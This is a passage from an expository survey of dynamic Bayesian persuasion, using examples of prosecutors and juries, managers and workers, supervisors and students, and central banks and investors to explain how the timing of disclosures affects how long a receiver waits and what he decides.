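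Saeedi and colleagues prove this by writing the receiver's payoff as a function of the sender's. If the sender discounts at rate s and ends up with x, the informed jury gets (1 − sx)^(0.1/s). This function is convex when s is below 0.1, so both sides can gain from a gamble, and concave when s is above 0.1. They also explain the result through the marginal cost of engagement, which is what the receiver loses from a moment's extra delay divided by what the sender gains from it. When the receiver is the less patient party, this cost falls over time, so the sender benefits from giving away some information early in order to reach the later dates, when the cost is lower.

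If the prior is not 1/2, a patient sender begins by revealing only the state that the receiver thinks more likely. At a prior of 0.3, she releases only proof of innocence, so the jury's belief in guilt rises while no proof arrives. Once the belief reaches 1/2, where learning the truth is most valuable to the jury, she reveals both states at the same constant rate. For this jury the first phase is instantaneous and is the same as the prosecutor's best static signal, which leaves 60% of cases undecided. A sender who does not discount then keeps the jury waiting for 0.6 × 10 = 6 days on average, compared with 3.6 days if she reveals the truth on a fixed date. In decisions where the receiver's best action changes smoothly with his belief, the first phase is gradual. Koh and Sanguanmoo find the same two phases for a receiver with many actions and a sender with a convex payoff.

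### When the two sides disagree about the odds

So far the sender and the receiver have shared a prior. Saeedi and colleagues also let them hold different priors and know that they disagree. Suppose the receiver gives guilt a probability of 1/2 and the sender gives it 0.3, and she reveals whichever state is true at a rate of 0.1 a day. If she switches to revealing guilt at a rate of 0.2 and says nothing about innocence, the receiver still expects news at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but she expects him to stop at a rate of only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If his payoff from stopping varies smoothly with his belief, a brief switch leaves his expected payoff unchanged to first order.

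Saeedi and colleagues call this strategy catering to the bias, since the early news concerns the state that the receiver thinks more likely than the sender does. She expects to give up little by promising such news because she doubts that she will have to deliver it. If she is the more patient party, she also wants to move his belief towards the point where he values the truth most, but the motive to cater to his bias outweighs this if the disagreement is large enough. In extreme cases she never reveals the other state before the end.

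The result that an impatient sender should use a single date also fails under disagreement. Her best plan may start with a period of silence. She then reveals the receiver's favoured state with some probability, continues to reveal it at an increasing rate, and finally reveals the other state. The gradual phase lasts for some time however small the disagreement is.

The same mathematics describes a receiver who shares the sender's prior but gains more from learning one state than the other, a form of confirmation bias. Saeedi and colleagues connect this to a field experiment by Levy, published in 2021, in which Facebook's algorithm showed users fewer posts from outlets that opposed their views, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. This result fits the model, but an algorithm that only showed people what they were likely to click on would produce it too.

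If the sender cannot observe the receiver's belief, she cannot tailor the news to him. With two types of receiver, she first keeps both waiting, and may then release a signal that leads one type to stop while the other keeps waiting. The type who stops at that point may not have learned the truth, whereas a receiver with personalised news always learns it before he stops. In the numerical examples, news for a mixed audience arrives faster but is less accurate, and personalised news does not clearly increase polarisation.

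### When waiting has its own reward

A receiver may be working towards a reward as well as waiting for news, like the worker with a task of unknown length, and this changes what a risky plan looks like. Suppose a project takes a random time to finish, ten months on average. If the worker sees it through, a good project is worth 1 to him and a bad one −1, after effort and discounting. The project is good with probability 0.3, and only his manager knows whether it is. She gains from every month he works, whether the project is good or bad.

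She could use the prosecutor's static signal, identifying 4/7 of the bad projects to him at the start. This raises his belief that each of the others is good to 1/2, and he works on them until they are finished. Or she could say nothing at first and promise him the truth later. If he discounts at 0.1 a month, he will start every project as long as she promises to reveal it within 2.8 months.

The second plan gets more effort early and less later, so an impatient manager prefers it. If she discounts at 0.3 a month, it gives her 67% of what she would get if he finished every bad project, compared with 43% under the static signal. If she does not discount, it gives her 24%, while the static signal still gives her 43%. Good projects do not affect the comparison, because he finishes them under both plans.

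No other timetable does better. Let x be the fraction of the total loss on a bad project that the worker has suffered when he quits. He is willing to start only if the average of x is at most 3/7. The manager's gain from the project is proportional to 1 − (1 − x)^k. If she is less patient than he is, k is above 1 and the gain is concave in x, so she does best if he quits every bad project at the same date. If she is more patient, k is below 1 and the gain is convex, so she does best if he quits some bad projects immediately and finishes the others.

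As with the jury, an impatient sender prefers one late disclosure and a patient one prefers the riskiest gamble she can arrange. But the riskiest gamble here requires only one disclosure, at the start, because a worker with a belief of 1/2 is willing to finish the project without more news, whereas a jury at 1/2 needs regular news.

This changes if good projects tend to finish sooner, because a worker who hears nothing then grows more pessimistic the longer his project goes unfinished. Suppose good projects finish at a rate of 0.15 a month and bad ones at 0.1. A patient manager can keep the worker's belief constant by revealing bad projects at a rate of 0.05 a month, so that the absence of bad news exactly offsets the lack of progress. Disclosure over time now helps her even though she is patient.

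### When to expect an opening silence

All these senders want delay for its own sake. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and colleagues allow any finite number of states and let the sender also care about the state and the receiver's action. They use a multiplier that measures the value of the receiver's willingness to continue at each date, and show how far the curvature of the sender's payoff in time determines, by itself, the shape of the best plan.

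They focus on suspense, an opening period during which the receiver may hear inconclusive news but never stops. If the receiver trusts the sender's promises, the sender can stay silent during this period. As the promised date approaches, the receiver has less time left to wait, so he becomes more than willing to continue.

Their first theorem covers the case where the sender gains from delay and both parties' payoffs are convex in time, at least one of them strictly. If the plan ends before the last date in the model, the receiver must be just willing to continue at every date until the plan ends. This rules out an opening silence, which would leave the receiver with a surplus that the sender could use to spread the dates out further. The conditions hold for the prosecutor with payoff t², and also when the receiver discounts and the sender does not.

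The second theorem covers payoffs that are strictly concave in time for both parties. It limits the time between the first and last dates on which the receiver may stop. Suppose the jury's delay cost accelerates quickly enough to be strictly convex and is the same at every belief. On day t, the prosecutor gains 1.2 − 0.1t from another day if the case will end in conviction and 1 − 0.1t if it will end in acquittal. The last possible stopping date t₂ and the first one t₁ then satisfy

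1.2 − 0.1t₂ ≥ 1 − 0.1t₁, or t₂ ≤ t₁ + 2

So all verdicts come within two days of each other. If the gain from another day did not depend on the verdict, they would all come on the same date.

Koh and colleagues conclude that time-risk aversion makes an initial period of suspense necessary. Their theorem assumes some regularity conditions and that the receiver never stops at date 0. Without the latter assumption, there may be no suspense. For example, a prosecutor whose gain from delay is concave and starts well below the jury's delay cost will settle everything at date 0 with the static signal.

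Neither theorem applies when the parties' attitudes differ. A sender who enjoys the receiver's attention but discounts the future has a concave payoff, and a receiver who discounts a positive payoff has a convex one. The best plan can then take either form, as with the discount rates in the earlier table, so the sender has to compare the strength of the two attitudes.

### A sender who wants the receiver to stop in time

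A supervisor may want a student to persist with a project, but not forever. *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026) studies a sender whose payoff rises with the receiver's stopping date up to an ideal point and falls after it. The receiver works on a risky project until he has a breakthrough or switches to a safe alternative. Neither side knows whether the project is feasible, so both become more pessimistic the longer he works without a breakthrough. Only the sender knows how much a breakthrough would be worth to the receiver.

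Let p be the initial probability that the project is feasible, λ the rate of breakthroughs if it is, and r the discount rate. If a breakthrough is worth Y to the sender and the safe alternative is worth Z, her ideal stopping date is

t* = (1/λ) · ln[ p/(1 − p) × (λY − (λ + r)Z)/(rZ) ]

or zero if this is negative or undefined. The receiver's ideal date has the same form, with his own expected value of a breakthrough in place of Y.

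Suppose p = 1/2, breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.1 a month, and both sides discount at 0.01 a month. The safe alternative is worth 1 to each side. A breakthrough is worth 1.5 to the supervisor. To the student, it is worth 2 on a high-quality project and 1 on a low-quality one. The supervisor wants the student to stop after 13.9 months. If he knew the quality was high, he would continue for 22 months, and if he knew it was low, he would never start. If he believes the quality is high with probability 0.3, he stops after 6.9 months.

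If the supervisor can speak only at the start, concavification gives the best signal. She says nothing if the student's belief in high quality is between 0.31 and 0.81, where their wishes are close enough. If his belief is below 0.31, she sometimes reveals that the quality is low, so that silence raises his belief to 0.31. If it is above 0.81, she sometimes reveals that the quality is high, so that silence lowers his belief to 0.81.

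Over time she can do much better with a pessimistic student. The table shows her payoff as a percentage above the value of the safe alternative. If she could choose the date herself, she would get 7.8%.

| Student's initial belief | No information | Best signal at the outset | Best plan over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| 0.3 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 7.6% |
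| 0.6 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Chen and Liu prove that the best plan needs at most two disclosures. One, the accelerator, comes before the supervisor's ideal date and reveals some of the low-quality projects. A student who does not hear this bad news becomes more confident and keeps going. The other, the brake, comes after that date and confirms some of the high-quality projects. A student who does not hear this good news stops.

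With an initial belief of 0.25, the plan uses both. After 9.8 months, the supervisor ends 82% of the low-quality projects that are still running. After 15.6 months, she tells the student to stop if the quality is low, and also in 72% of the cases where it is high. He obeys because hearing this leaves his belief in high quality at about 0.58, and with that belief he would choose to stop on that date. In the other 28% of high-quality cases, he learns that the quality is high and continues until month 22.

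At 0.3, the accelerator is enough. The supervisor ends 63% of the low-quality projects after 10.5 months, and the student stops the others after 14.7 months without hearing anything more. At 0.1, to get him to start, she has to promise that she will tell him the whole truth after 3.3 months. At 0.5 or above, he will reach her ideal date unaided, so the best plan is the static one. Below 0.5, the plan depends on her ability to commit to it.

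The two disclosures affect each other. If the accelerator makes the student too confident, he will be harder to stop later, but he has less reason to keep working until the brake comes if it reveals too little. After her ideal date, the supervisor wants him to stop as soon as possible, and promising more news would encourage him to stay. She can therefore give all the remaining news on that date and let him choose when to stop.

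### Comparing attitudes date by date

The accelerator is a single disclosure because the supervisor is more sensitive to time risk than the student. Chen and Liu measure sensitivity with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, which economists normally use for attitudes to risky amounts of money. For a payoff u(t), it is

R(t) = −u″(t)/u′(t)

Dividing by the slope lets us compare a sender who gains from delay with a receiver who loses from it. If the sender's coefficient is at least as high as the receiver's throughout a period, she discloses information on at most one date in that period. If hers is lower, the receiver must be just willing to continue whenever she discloses information during the period. Otherwise she could split that disclosure between an earlier and a later date and lengthen the average wait.

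Applying the coefficient to the earlier cases shows what they have in common.

| Case | Sender's coefficient | Receiver's coefficient | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay cost, sender's payoff √t | 1/(2t) | 0 | One date |
| Fixed delay cost, sender's payoff t² | −1/t | 0 | A chance every day |
| Both discount, sender at rate s, jury at 0.1 | s | 0.1 | One date if s > 0.1, gradual if s < 0.1 |
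| Bad project, manager discounts at s, worker at 0.1 | s + 0.1 | 0.2 | One late date if s > 0.1, at the outset if s < 0.1 |

The last row shows why a lower coefficient for the sender does not guarantee gradual disclosure. Chen and Liu's condition sets how willing the receiver must be on the dates when news arrives, but there may be long gaps between those dates. In the jury's case, gaps would miss a chance to spread the dates further, while the worker can get through them without any news.

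The comparison also requires that the sender's problem reduce to choosing a single distribution of stopping dates. This condition holds if the receiver always learns the truth before he stops and the two states are symmetric, or if both sides want the same thing in one state, as with the good projects. It fails for a prosecutor who wants convictions, because she also has to choose what the jury believes when it stops.

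Comparing the coefficients date by date means that neither party has to be the more sensitive one throughout. Chen and Liu use this to study a student who is less patient than his supervisor. If he discounts heavily enough, his coefficient exceeds hers during part of the time before her ideal date. She may then reveal low-quality projects gradually during that stretch, with a larger disclosure before it, after it or both. The more impatient he is, the longer the stretch. If he ignores the future altogether, it runs from the date when he would have stopped on his own to her ideal date.

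## When the sender cares about both the verdict and its date

A prosecutor who values publicity only if she wins gains more from prolonging a case that ends in conviction than one that ends in acquittal. She therefore cares which cases last longest as well as how long they last on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo showed that the sender does not combine persuasion with waiting, but they assumed that an extra day is worth the same to her whichever verdict follows.

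Suppose a conviction at date t is worth 1 + 1.5t to the prosecutor and an acquittal is worth 0.5t. The prior is 0.3, and waiting costs the jury 1 per unit of time. At the earlier rate of 0.1 a day, a unit is ten days, so she gains 0.15 a day from cases she wins and 0.05 a day from cases she loses. The static benchmark is 0.6. With a single signal at date T, the probability of conviction is 0.6 − T, and her payoff is

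(0.6 − T)(1 + 1.5T) + (0.4 + T)(0.5T) = 0.6 + 0.1T − T²

If all cases must end on the same date, the best date is 0.05, half a day into the trial, which raises her payoff only to 0.6025. She can get 0.664 by ending different cases on different dates. Koh and colleagues find such plans by extending concavification from beliefs to pairs of beliefs and dates.

### Concavifying over beliefs and dates

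The sender chooses f, the joint distribution of the receiver's final belief and stopping date. It must average to the prior and meet the conditional obedience constraint at every date. Koh and colleagues give each of these constraints a multiplier, λ(s), and add them to the sender's payoff to form a Lagrangian:

L(f, λ) = E[V(μ_τ, τ)] + Σₛ λ(s) · P(τ > s) · { E[U(μ_τ, τ) | τ > s] − U(E[μ_τ | τ > s], s) }

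The expression in braces is the receiver's interim surplus at date s, and P(τ > s) is the probability that he is still waiting then. The multiplier is nonnegative and measures how much the sender would gain if the constraint at date s were slightly looser. It is zero on any date when the receiver strictly prefers to continue. In continuous time the sum becomes an integral.

The next step is to work out what one more case ending at belief μ and date t would add to the Lagrangian. Koh and colleagues' answer is an augmented payoff, which we can write as

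A(μ, t) = V(μ, t) + Σ λ(s) · [U(μ, t) − ℓₛ(μ)], summing over all dates s < t

Here ℓₛ is the straight line that touches the receiver's payoff U(·, s) at the average belief of those still waiting after date s. If U has a kink at that belief, ℓₛ can be any line through the kink that stays below U. A receiver who stops at t was waiting on every earlier date, and the prospect of the payoff U(μ, t) gave him a reason to wait. But his final belief also counts towards the average belief on which he could have acted earlier, and the term ℓₛ(μ) subtracts the value of that option.

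The first-order condition says that some straight line lies on or above A at every date and touches it wherever the plan ends a case:

A(μ, t) ≤ a₀(1 − μ) + a₁μ for every μ and t, with equality at every pair that f uses

This is concavification again, except that a single line must lie on or above the payoffs from all dates. a₀ and a₁ are the line's heights at beliefs 0 and 1.

A plan that passes this test is optimal. Because U is convex, the lines ℓₛ lie below it, so under any other plan that the receiver would follow, the terms added to V average at least the interim surplus, which is never negative. The sender's expected payoff is therefore at most E[A(μ_τ, τ)]. Since final beliefs average to the prior, this is at most the height of the line at the prior, which the plan f reaches. Koh and colleagues also prove a near-converse, that if payoffs change continuously with time and information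 is valuable to the receiver at the prior, every optimal plan has multipliers of this kind.

Their recipe for finding a plan has three steps:

1. Treat the multipliers as known, and find the beliefs at which A is highest relative to a straight line on each date.
2. Require these high points to touch the same line on every date when the plan ends cases. This gives an equation for the multipliers, usually a differential equation.
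3. Solve it, then use the receiver's indifference on dates with positive multipliers to work out how quickly the news must arrive.

The differential equation's only unknown is a function of time, however complicated the sender's possible plans are. When the equation has no closed-form solution, a computer can find the best beliefs date by date for given multipliers and then adjust the multipliers by gradient descent. The adjustment is a convex problem, so the search does not stop at a local optimum that is worse than the global one.

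With only one date there are no multipliers, A is just V, and the line is the one that touches cav V at the prior. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) interprets the corresponding object in static persuasion as a price function. For the static prosecutor the line is 2μ, so the price is 2 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one. An extra guilty defendant brings the prosecutor two convictions, his own and that of an innocent defendant in the same bin. An extra innocent defendant brings her nothing, because she already has more of them than she can get convicted.

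### A search for proof of innocence

The prosecutor's best plan in the example starts like the static signal. Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 of them guilty, she clears 400 innocent ones at date 0. The jury then believes that each of the other 600 is guilty with probability 1/2 and would be willing to convict them all, but she promises to keep looking for proof of innocence until date 0.5.

The proof has to arrive at a rate of exactly 1. The jury loses dt by waiting for a short interval dt, and proof that arrives in that interval prevents a wrongful conviction, which is worth 1 to the jury. A slower search would not be worth waiting for, and a faster one would give the jury more than it needs. The number of open cases falls as 600e^(−t), while all 300 guilty defendants stay among them, so the jury's belief in guilt rises as 0.5e^t. That belief would reach certainty at date ln 2 (about 0.69).

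Koh and colleagues call a stage like this action-targeting. The news ends some cases at random dates, always with the same verdict (here, acquittal), while the rest move towards the other verdict on a fixed date.

By date 0.5 the prosecutor has cleared another 236 innocent defendants. The jury then convicts the remaining 364. Of these, 300 are guilty, so its belief that each is guilty is 300/364 = 0.824. Each conviction is worth 1.75 to the prosecutor, for an average of 0.364 × 1.75 = 0.637 per defendant, and the acquittals after date 0 add 0.027, so her payoff is 0.664. The jury is right 93.6% of the time and waits 0.236 on average, so its payoff is 0.936 − 0.236 = 0.7, the same as if it had acquitted everyone at the start.

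The table compares this plan with others that the jury would also follow.

| Plan | Convictions | Average wait | Prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static signal at date 0 | 60% | 0 | 0.600 |
| One signal at date 0.05 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.603 |
| Clear 40% at date 0, then one signal at date 0.25 | 45% | 0.15 | 0.638 |
| Clear 40% at date 0, then search until date 0.5 | 36% | 0.24 | 0.664 |
| Clear 40% at date 0, then search until the truth is known | 30% | 0.30 | 0.658 |
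| Reveal the truth at date 0.3 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.540 |

Every plan in the table convicts all the guilty defendants and gives the jury a payoff of 0.7. Delay also reduces the probability of conviction at the same rate as before, since in each row that probability is 0.6 minus the average wait. The prosecutor's payoff still varies, because the plans delay different cases. The last two rows have the same verdicts and the same average wait, but the search gives her 0.118 more. It keeps every guilty defendant's case open until date 0.69 and ends the innocent defendants' cases at date 0.13 on average, so most of the delay falls on the guilty defendants' cases, where she values it most.

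She stops the search at date 0.5 because further delay would lose her more than it gains. If she searches for another moment dt at date t, a fraction dt of the open cases end in acquittal instead of conviction. She loses (1 + 1.5t) − 0.5t = 1 + t on each of those and gains 1.5dt on each of the others. The loss and the gain are equal when 1 + t = 1.5, so t = 0.5.

That only compares searches of different lengths. To rule out every other plan, we need the multipliers. They consist of a lump of 0.5 + e^(−0.5) ≈ 1.107 at date 0, followed by λ(s) = e^(s−0.5) per unit of time until date 0.5, and nothing after that. At date 0 the average belief of those still waiting is 1/2, where U has its kink, and we can use the line ℓ₀(μ) = 1 − μ. After that their belief is above 1/2, so ℓₛ(μ) = μ − s. The augmented payoff is then easy to compute:

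- At belief 0, A is zero on every date up to 0.5 and negative afterwards.
- At beliefs between 0 and 1/2, A is never above zero.
- At beliefs of 1/2 or more, on any date after 0 and up to 0.5, A(μ, t) = 2.213μ + (0.5 + t − e^(t−0.5)). The bracket is zero at t = 0.5 and negative before it. After date 0.5, A stays at 2.213μ.
- At date 0 no multipliers apply, so A is 1 when the jury convicts. The line 2.213μ is at least 1.107 there.

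So A never rises above the line 2.213μ, and it touches the line at each belief and date where the plan ends a case. At the prior of 0.3 the line has a height of 0.664, so no plan can give the prosecutor more than 0.664, which is the payoff from the search.

When the prosecutor can use delay, each additional guilty defendant adds 2.213 to her payoff instead of 2, and an additional innocent one still adds nothing. These values are the same at every prior below 1/2, so the option to delay raises her payoff by 10.7% at all of them. Only the number of innocent defendants she clears at date 0 changes with the prior.

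### How much a conviction is worth

If the fixed value of a conviction is w instead of 1 and the gains from delay are unchanged, the prosecutor loses w + t in convictions by searching for an extra moment. She therefore stops at date 1.5 − w or when the jury learns the truth, whichever comes first.

| Fixed value of a conviction | End of search | Belief at conviction | Convictions | Prosecutor's payoff | Static benchmark |
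|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 1 | 30% | 0.598 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 36% | 0.664 | 0.600 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 44% | 0.744 | 0.720 |
| 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 54% | 0.843 | 0.840 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.6w | 0.6w |

As the value of a conviction to the prosecutor, w, rises, she gives the jury less information beyond the static signal, and the trial ends sooner, with the jury less certain. Once w reaches 1.5, she gives only the static signal, because each unit of average delay gains her at most 1.5 and loses her at least w in convictions.

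Koh and colleagues give the general condition for a prosecutor with these complementary aims. If her gains from delay do not accelerate too quickly, the static signal is optimal when the fixed value of a conviction is at least the ratio of her initial gain to the jury's cost, both per unit of delay.

### Opening with silence

The search in the example begins at date 0 because the prosecutor's gains from delay are linear. Suppose instead that these gains flatten out as the public loses interest, so that a conviction at date t is worth 1 + 3t − 2t² to her and an acquittal is worth 2t − 2t². Another unit of time is then worth 3 − 4t in a case she will win and 2 − 4t in a case she will lose, and the difference is still 1.

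Her best plan is now to say nothing until date 0.177, when she clears 58% of the defendants and the jury's belief that the others are guilty jumps to 0.71. She then searches for proof of innocence at the same rate as before until date 0.4, when the jury convicts the remaining 34% because its belief in their guilt has reached 0.89.

The silent stage is an example of suspense. The jury's interim surplus rises from 0 to 0.177, so the constraint is loose and the multipliers are zero between date 0 and the first disclosure.

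The prosecutor's payoff is 0.838. She would get at most 0.811 if she skipped the silence and started her search at date 0, and 0.813 if she sent a single signal on the best date. The silence helps because she benefits from the early moments of a case even if it ends in acquittal. At date 0, another unit of time in such a case is worth 2 to her. Delaying the acquittal lowers the jury's payoff by 1 per unit of time, and this loss has a weight of 1.29 under the multipliers. She therefore stays silent at first and starts to clear defendants when the value of more time to her has fallen to 1.29.

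Koh and colleagues express these choices as two conditions. Write h₁(t) and h₀(t) for the prosecutor's gains from delay when the case ends in conviction and acquittal, Λ(t) for the sum of the multipliers up to date t, and measure time so that the jury loses 1 per unit. If the search starts at t₁ and ends at t₂, then

h₀′(t₁) = Λ(t₁) if t₁ > 0, and w + h₁(t₂) − h₀(t₂) = h₁′(t₂)

If the search starts at once, the multipliers only have to be at least h₀′(0). In the linear case, Λ starts at 1.107 and h₀′ is 0.5, so the sender has no reason to stay silent.

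The curvature of the gains determines how long the search lasts. Suppose the value of another unit of time falls at rate q for both verdicts, and the difference between the verdicts stays at 1 per unit. The search lasts ln(1 + 1/q) in any plan that opens with silence. This is 0.223 at q = 4, as in the example, and 0.118 at q = 8. A prosecutor who is more averse to time risk brings the verdicts closer together in time. As q grows, the plan approaches one disclosure on a fixed date, in line with the general results on time-risk attitudes.

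In a search for innocence, every conviction comes on the same date, and only the acquittal dates are random. If the prosecutor's gains accelerated sharply, she might prefer to randomize the conviction dates too, and the conditions above would no longer guarantee that this kind of plan is best.

### When delay is worth more after an acquittal

So far, persuasion and delay have been complements for the prosecutor, meaning that delay is worth more to her when she gets the verdict she wants. They are substitutes if delay is worth more when she does not get it. Koh and colleagues give the example of an adviser who is paid for her time, plus a bonus if the client takes a particular action, up to a cap on her total pay. If the bonus alone reaches the cap, she gains nothing from delay when the client takes that action.

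Suppose the prosecutor works under such a contract. She gets 1 for a conviction on any date. If the jury acquits, she gets 2 per unit of time the trial lasted, up to 1. She would now like either to win early or to prolong the case.

Her best plan is to search for proof of guilt. She clears nobody at the start, so the jury's belief in guilt begins at the prior of 0.3, at which it would acquit. Proof of guilt arrives at a rate of 1 and prevents a wrongful acquittal each time, so the jury is again just willing to wait. As long as no proof arrives, the jury's belief in guilt falls, following 1 − 0.7e^t, and reaches zero at date 0.357, when the jury acquits everyone who is left.

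The jury convicts the 30% who are guilty, at random dates that average 0.17. It acquits the other 70% at date 0.357, and each of these acquittals is worth 0.713 to the prosecutor. Her payoff is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.713 = 0.799. The jury makes no mistakes but waits 0.3 on average, so it still gets 0.7.

The multipliers show that she cannot do better. They start with a lump of 1.4 at date 0 and continue as 1.4e^s until the search ends. The line that covers the augmented payoff rises from 0.113 at belief 0 to 2.4 at belief 1, with a height of 0.799 at belief 0.3. An innocent defendant now has positive value to her because she earns something from the time his case takes.

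The table shows what both prosecutors would get from each kind of search. In the search for innocence, a prosecutor clears 40% of defendants at date 0 and chooses the best date to stop, which may be date 0 itself. In the search for guilt, she starts from the prior and again chooses the best date to stop.

| Prosecutor | Static signal | Search for innocence | Search for guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements: 1 + 1.5t and 0.5t | 0.600 | 0.664 | 0.500 |
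| Substitutes: 1 and 2t, capped at 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.799 |

Neither prosecutor does better with the wrong search than with the static signal. A search for innocence ends the acquittals early and leaves the convictions until last, which suits a prosecutor who wants her successes to be long. A search for guilt does the reverse. In the 2024 version of the paper, Koh and colleagues called these tactics "Alibi" and "Fingerprint". Economists often assume that news arrives in one of these forms, as proof of one state at a random time, but here the sender could choose any process and this one suits her best.

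A search for innocence may stop while the jury still has doubts, because a conviction at a belief of 0.82 is as good for the prosecutor as one at certainty. Koh and colleagues show that a search for guilt has to go on until the truth is known, unless the prosecutor has come to prefer an acquittal by the time it stops. If she still preferred a conviction, stopping earlier would waste evidence, as in the static case, because the jury would acquit defendants it still suspects.

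### More than two states

When there are many possible states, the sender also has to decide which to reveal first. In the 2024 version of the paper, a start-up is developing a product of uncertain quality. A potential user discounts the future and decides when to stop following the product and whether to adopt it. The start-up wants the user to think highly of the product. It gains from the user's continued attention if the quality is above some cutoff and loses from it if the quality is below.

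If the firm's cutoff is at least as high as the quality at which the user would be willing to adopt, the best campaign divides the possible qualities into three groups:

- The firm reveals mediocre qualities immediately.
- It reveals bad qualities at random dates, starting with the least bad.
- It reveals good qualities on fixed dates, starting with the least good.

Information about a mediocre product is worth little to the user, since adopting and refusing would give nearly the same payoff. The firm therefore cannot use it to hold his attention for long. Extreme qualities matter more to his decision, so the firm reveals them later. It wants the good cases to last, so it reveals bad products at random times and good ones on fixed dates. The prosecutor with complementary aims searched for innocence for the same reason.

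The June 2026 version extends this idea to a continuum of states, with a central bank as the sender and an investor as the receiver. The state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the value of a risky investment. The investor chooses between this investment and a safe alternative worth 0.5, and discounts the future. The bank's payoff from a decision at date t is proportional to (m − θ)t, where m is the investor's final estimate of the state and θ is a cutoff, so the bank gains from delay when m is above θ and loses from it when m is below.

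Both payoffs depend on the investor's belief only through its mean, m, which makes the problem manageable but adds a constraint. The investor's estimates cannot be more spread out than the states, so the bank cannot, for example, make him certain that the investment is worth 1 more often than it actually is. Koh and colleagues handle this constraint with a second multiplier, a convex function of m that serves the same purpose as the straight line in the two-state problem. *The Persuasion Duality* uses a price function in the same way for static problems in which only the expected state matters.

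The bank's best policy is dynamic tail-censorship. At date 0, it reveals the state if it lies between a lower threshold α and an upper threshold β. After that, α falls towards 0 and β rises towards 1, and the bank reveals the state when one of the thresholds reaches it. An investor who has heard nothing by date t therefore knows that the state is in one of the tails, below α(t) or above β(t).

For example, suppose every state is equally likely, the investor discounts at 0.1 a month, and θ = 0.6. The thresholds begin at 0.153 and 0.6.

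| Months | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Chance that the bank is still silent | Chance of a low state, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.153 | 0.6 | 55% | 28% |
| 1.1 | 0.068 | 0.7 | 37% | 18% |
| 2.0 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 23% | 11% |
| 2.7 | 0.006 | 0.9 | 11% | 5% |
| 3.2 | 0 | 1 | 0% | – |

Silence at date 0 raises the investor's estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, because it rules out the middle range and leaves more high states than low ones. Each further day of silence raises the estimate again and makes the remaining possibilities more extreme. After two months, the investment is worth either at least 0.8 or almost nothing.

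The thresholds follow from two conditions. One is that good news never surprises the investor. His estimate during silence always equals β(t), so when the bank reveals a state of 0.7, he already expected 0.7 on average. With equally likely states, this requires

α = β − √(2β − 1)

The investor must also be just willing to wait. When his estimate is β, he loses about 0.1β by waiting a month. Bad news lets him take 0.5 instead of an investment worth only α, so to offset this loss it must arrive at a monthly rate of 0.1β/(0.5 − α). The rate starts at 0.17 and rises to 0.2. Good news gives him no reason to wait, because he would have invested anyway.

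The bank could instead reveal everything at the end, but it would then delay low states as long as high ones. Under tail-censorship, the bank can reveal a low state at any time, while it reveals the highest states last. It also reveals the lowest states late, even though it dislikes delaying them, because the chance of avoiding a very bad investment makes the investor willing to wait.

The size of the middle range depends on the bank's cutoff θ. If θ is 0.5 or lower, the range disappears, so the bank reveals nothing at date 0 and the process takes 4.8 months. If θ is 0.8, the bank immediately reveals every state between 0.025 and 0.8, and the process takes 1.2 months.

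Unlike the jury, the investor can also benefit. At θ = 0.6 he expects 0.56, compared with 0.5 under no information, because the bank tells him about middling states at once and asks for no waiting in return. The jury did not benefit because the prosecutor gained from delay in every case, so she used any surplus to lengthen the trial. The bank does not want to lengthen the wait when the state is below its cutoff. At θ = 0.5 it no longer provides information about middling states without asking for waiting in return, and the investor's expected payoff falls back to 0.5.

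## Whether the sender must be able to bind herself

A jury with a prior of 0.3 will wait three days for the truth if it trusts the prosecutor to reveal it on day 3. But by day 3 the jury has already waited, and a prosecutor who wants more time would rather postpone the truth again. A prosecutor who wants convictions would rather use her best static signal, which convicts 60% of defendants, than reveal the truth, which convicts 30%. A jury that foresees either change of plan will not wait even one day.

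Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must report the result of her test honestly, but she has only one test, so she makes no promises about later ones. A sender who promises to reveal something next week, or to stay silent after today, also needs intertemporal commitment, the ability to commit today to what she will disclose later. Economists have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much this ability helps the sender.

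### A product launch over two years

Orlov and colleagues study a receiver who holds a real option, the right to make an irreversible investment when he chooses. In one of their applications, a head office decides when to launch a product. Its payoff from launching is θX − I, where X is the size of the market, θ is how much customers will pay and I is the launch cost. Everyone can see X, which changes over time whatever anyone does. Nobody knows θ at first, but a product manager can run marketing studies about it, and both sides see the results. She can commit to the design of today's study but not to the design of later ones.

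Their two-period example shows how much she loses as a result. Suppose a good product has θ = 1, a bad one has θ = 0, and launching costs 1. The product is good with probability 0.3. The market size is 8 this year, and next year it will be 16 with probability 1/3 or 4 with probability 2/3. The head office discounts next year's payoff by a factor of 0.9. The manager never wants a launch.

Next year, if the market size is 16, the head office will launch at any belief above 1/16 that the product is good. The manager's best study identifies some of the good products and leaves the belief about the rest at 1/16, where the head office is willing to let the option expire. Like the prosecutor's static signal, this study is worth nothing to the receiver. The head office therefore chooses this year as if no study were coming. Launching now is worth 0.3 × 8 − 1 = 1.4 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.4 =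 1.26, so it would launch now.

To prevent this, the manager has to reveal some information today. She runs a study that identifies the product as good with probability 0.10, in which case the head office launches. Otherwise the head office's belief that the product is good falls to 0.22, where it is just willing to wait. The chance of a launch over the two years is 15.4%.

If the sender could commit, she would do better by offering a more informative study next year. The study only has to raise the chance of a launch in the large market from 25% to 28%, always for good products. Waiting is then worth 1.4 to the head office, so it does not launch this year, and the overall chance of a launch falls to 13.9%. Without commitment, the head office does not believe the offer, because next year the sender would prefer to run the less informative study.

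Now suppose the manager agrees that a good product should go ahead if the market reaches 16. She then wants to reveal the truth at 16, so she doesn't have to commit to doing so in advance. Waiting is worth 1.47 to the head office, more than the 1.4 from launching today, so the head office waits and she doesn't need to reveal anything this year.

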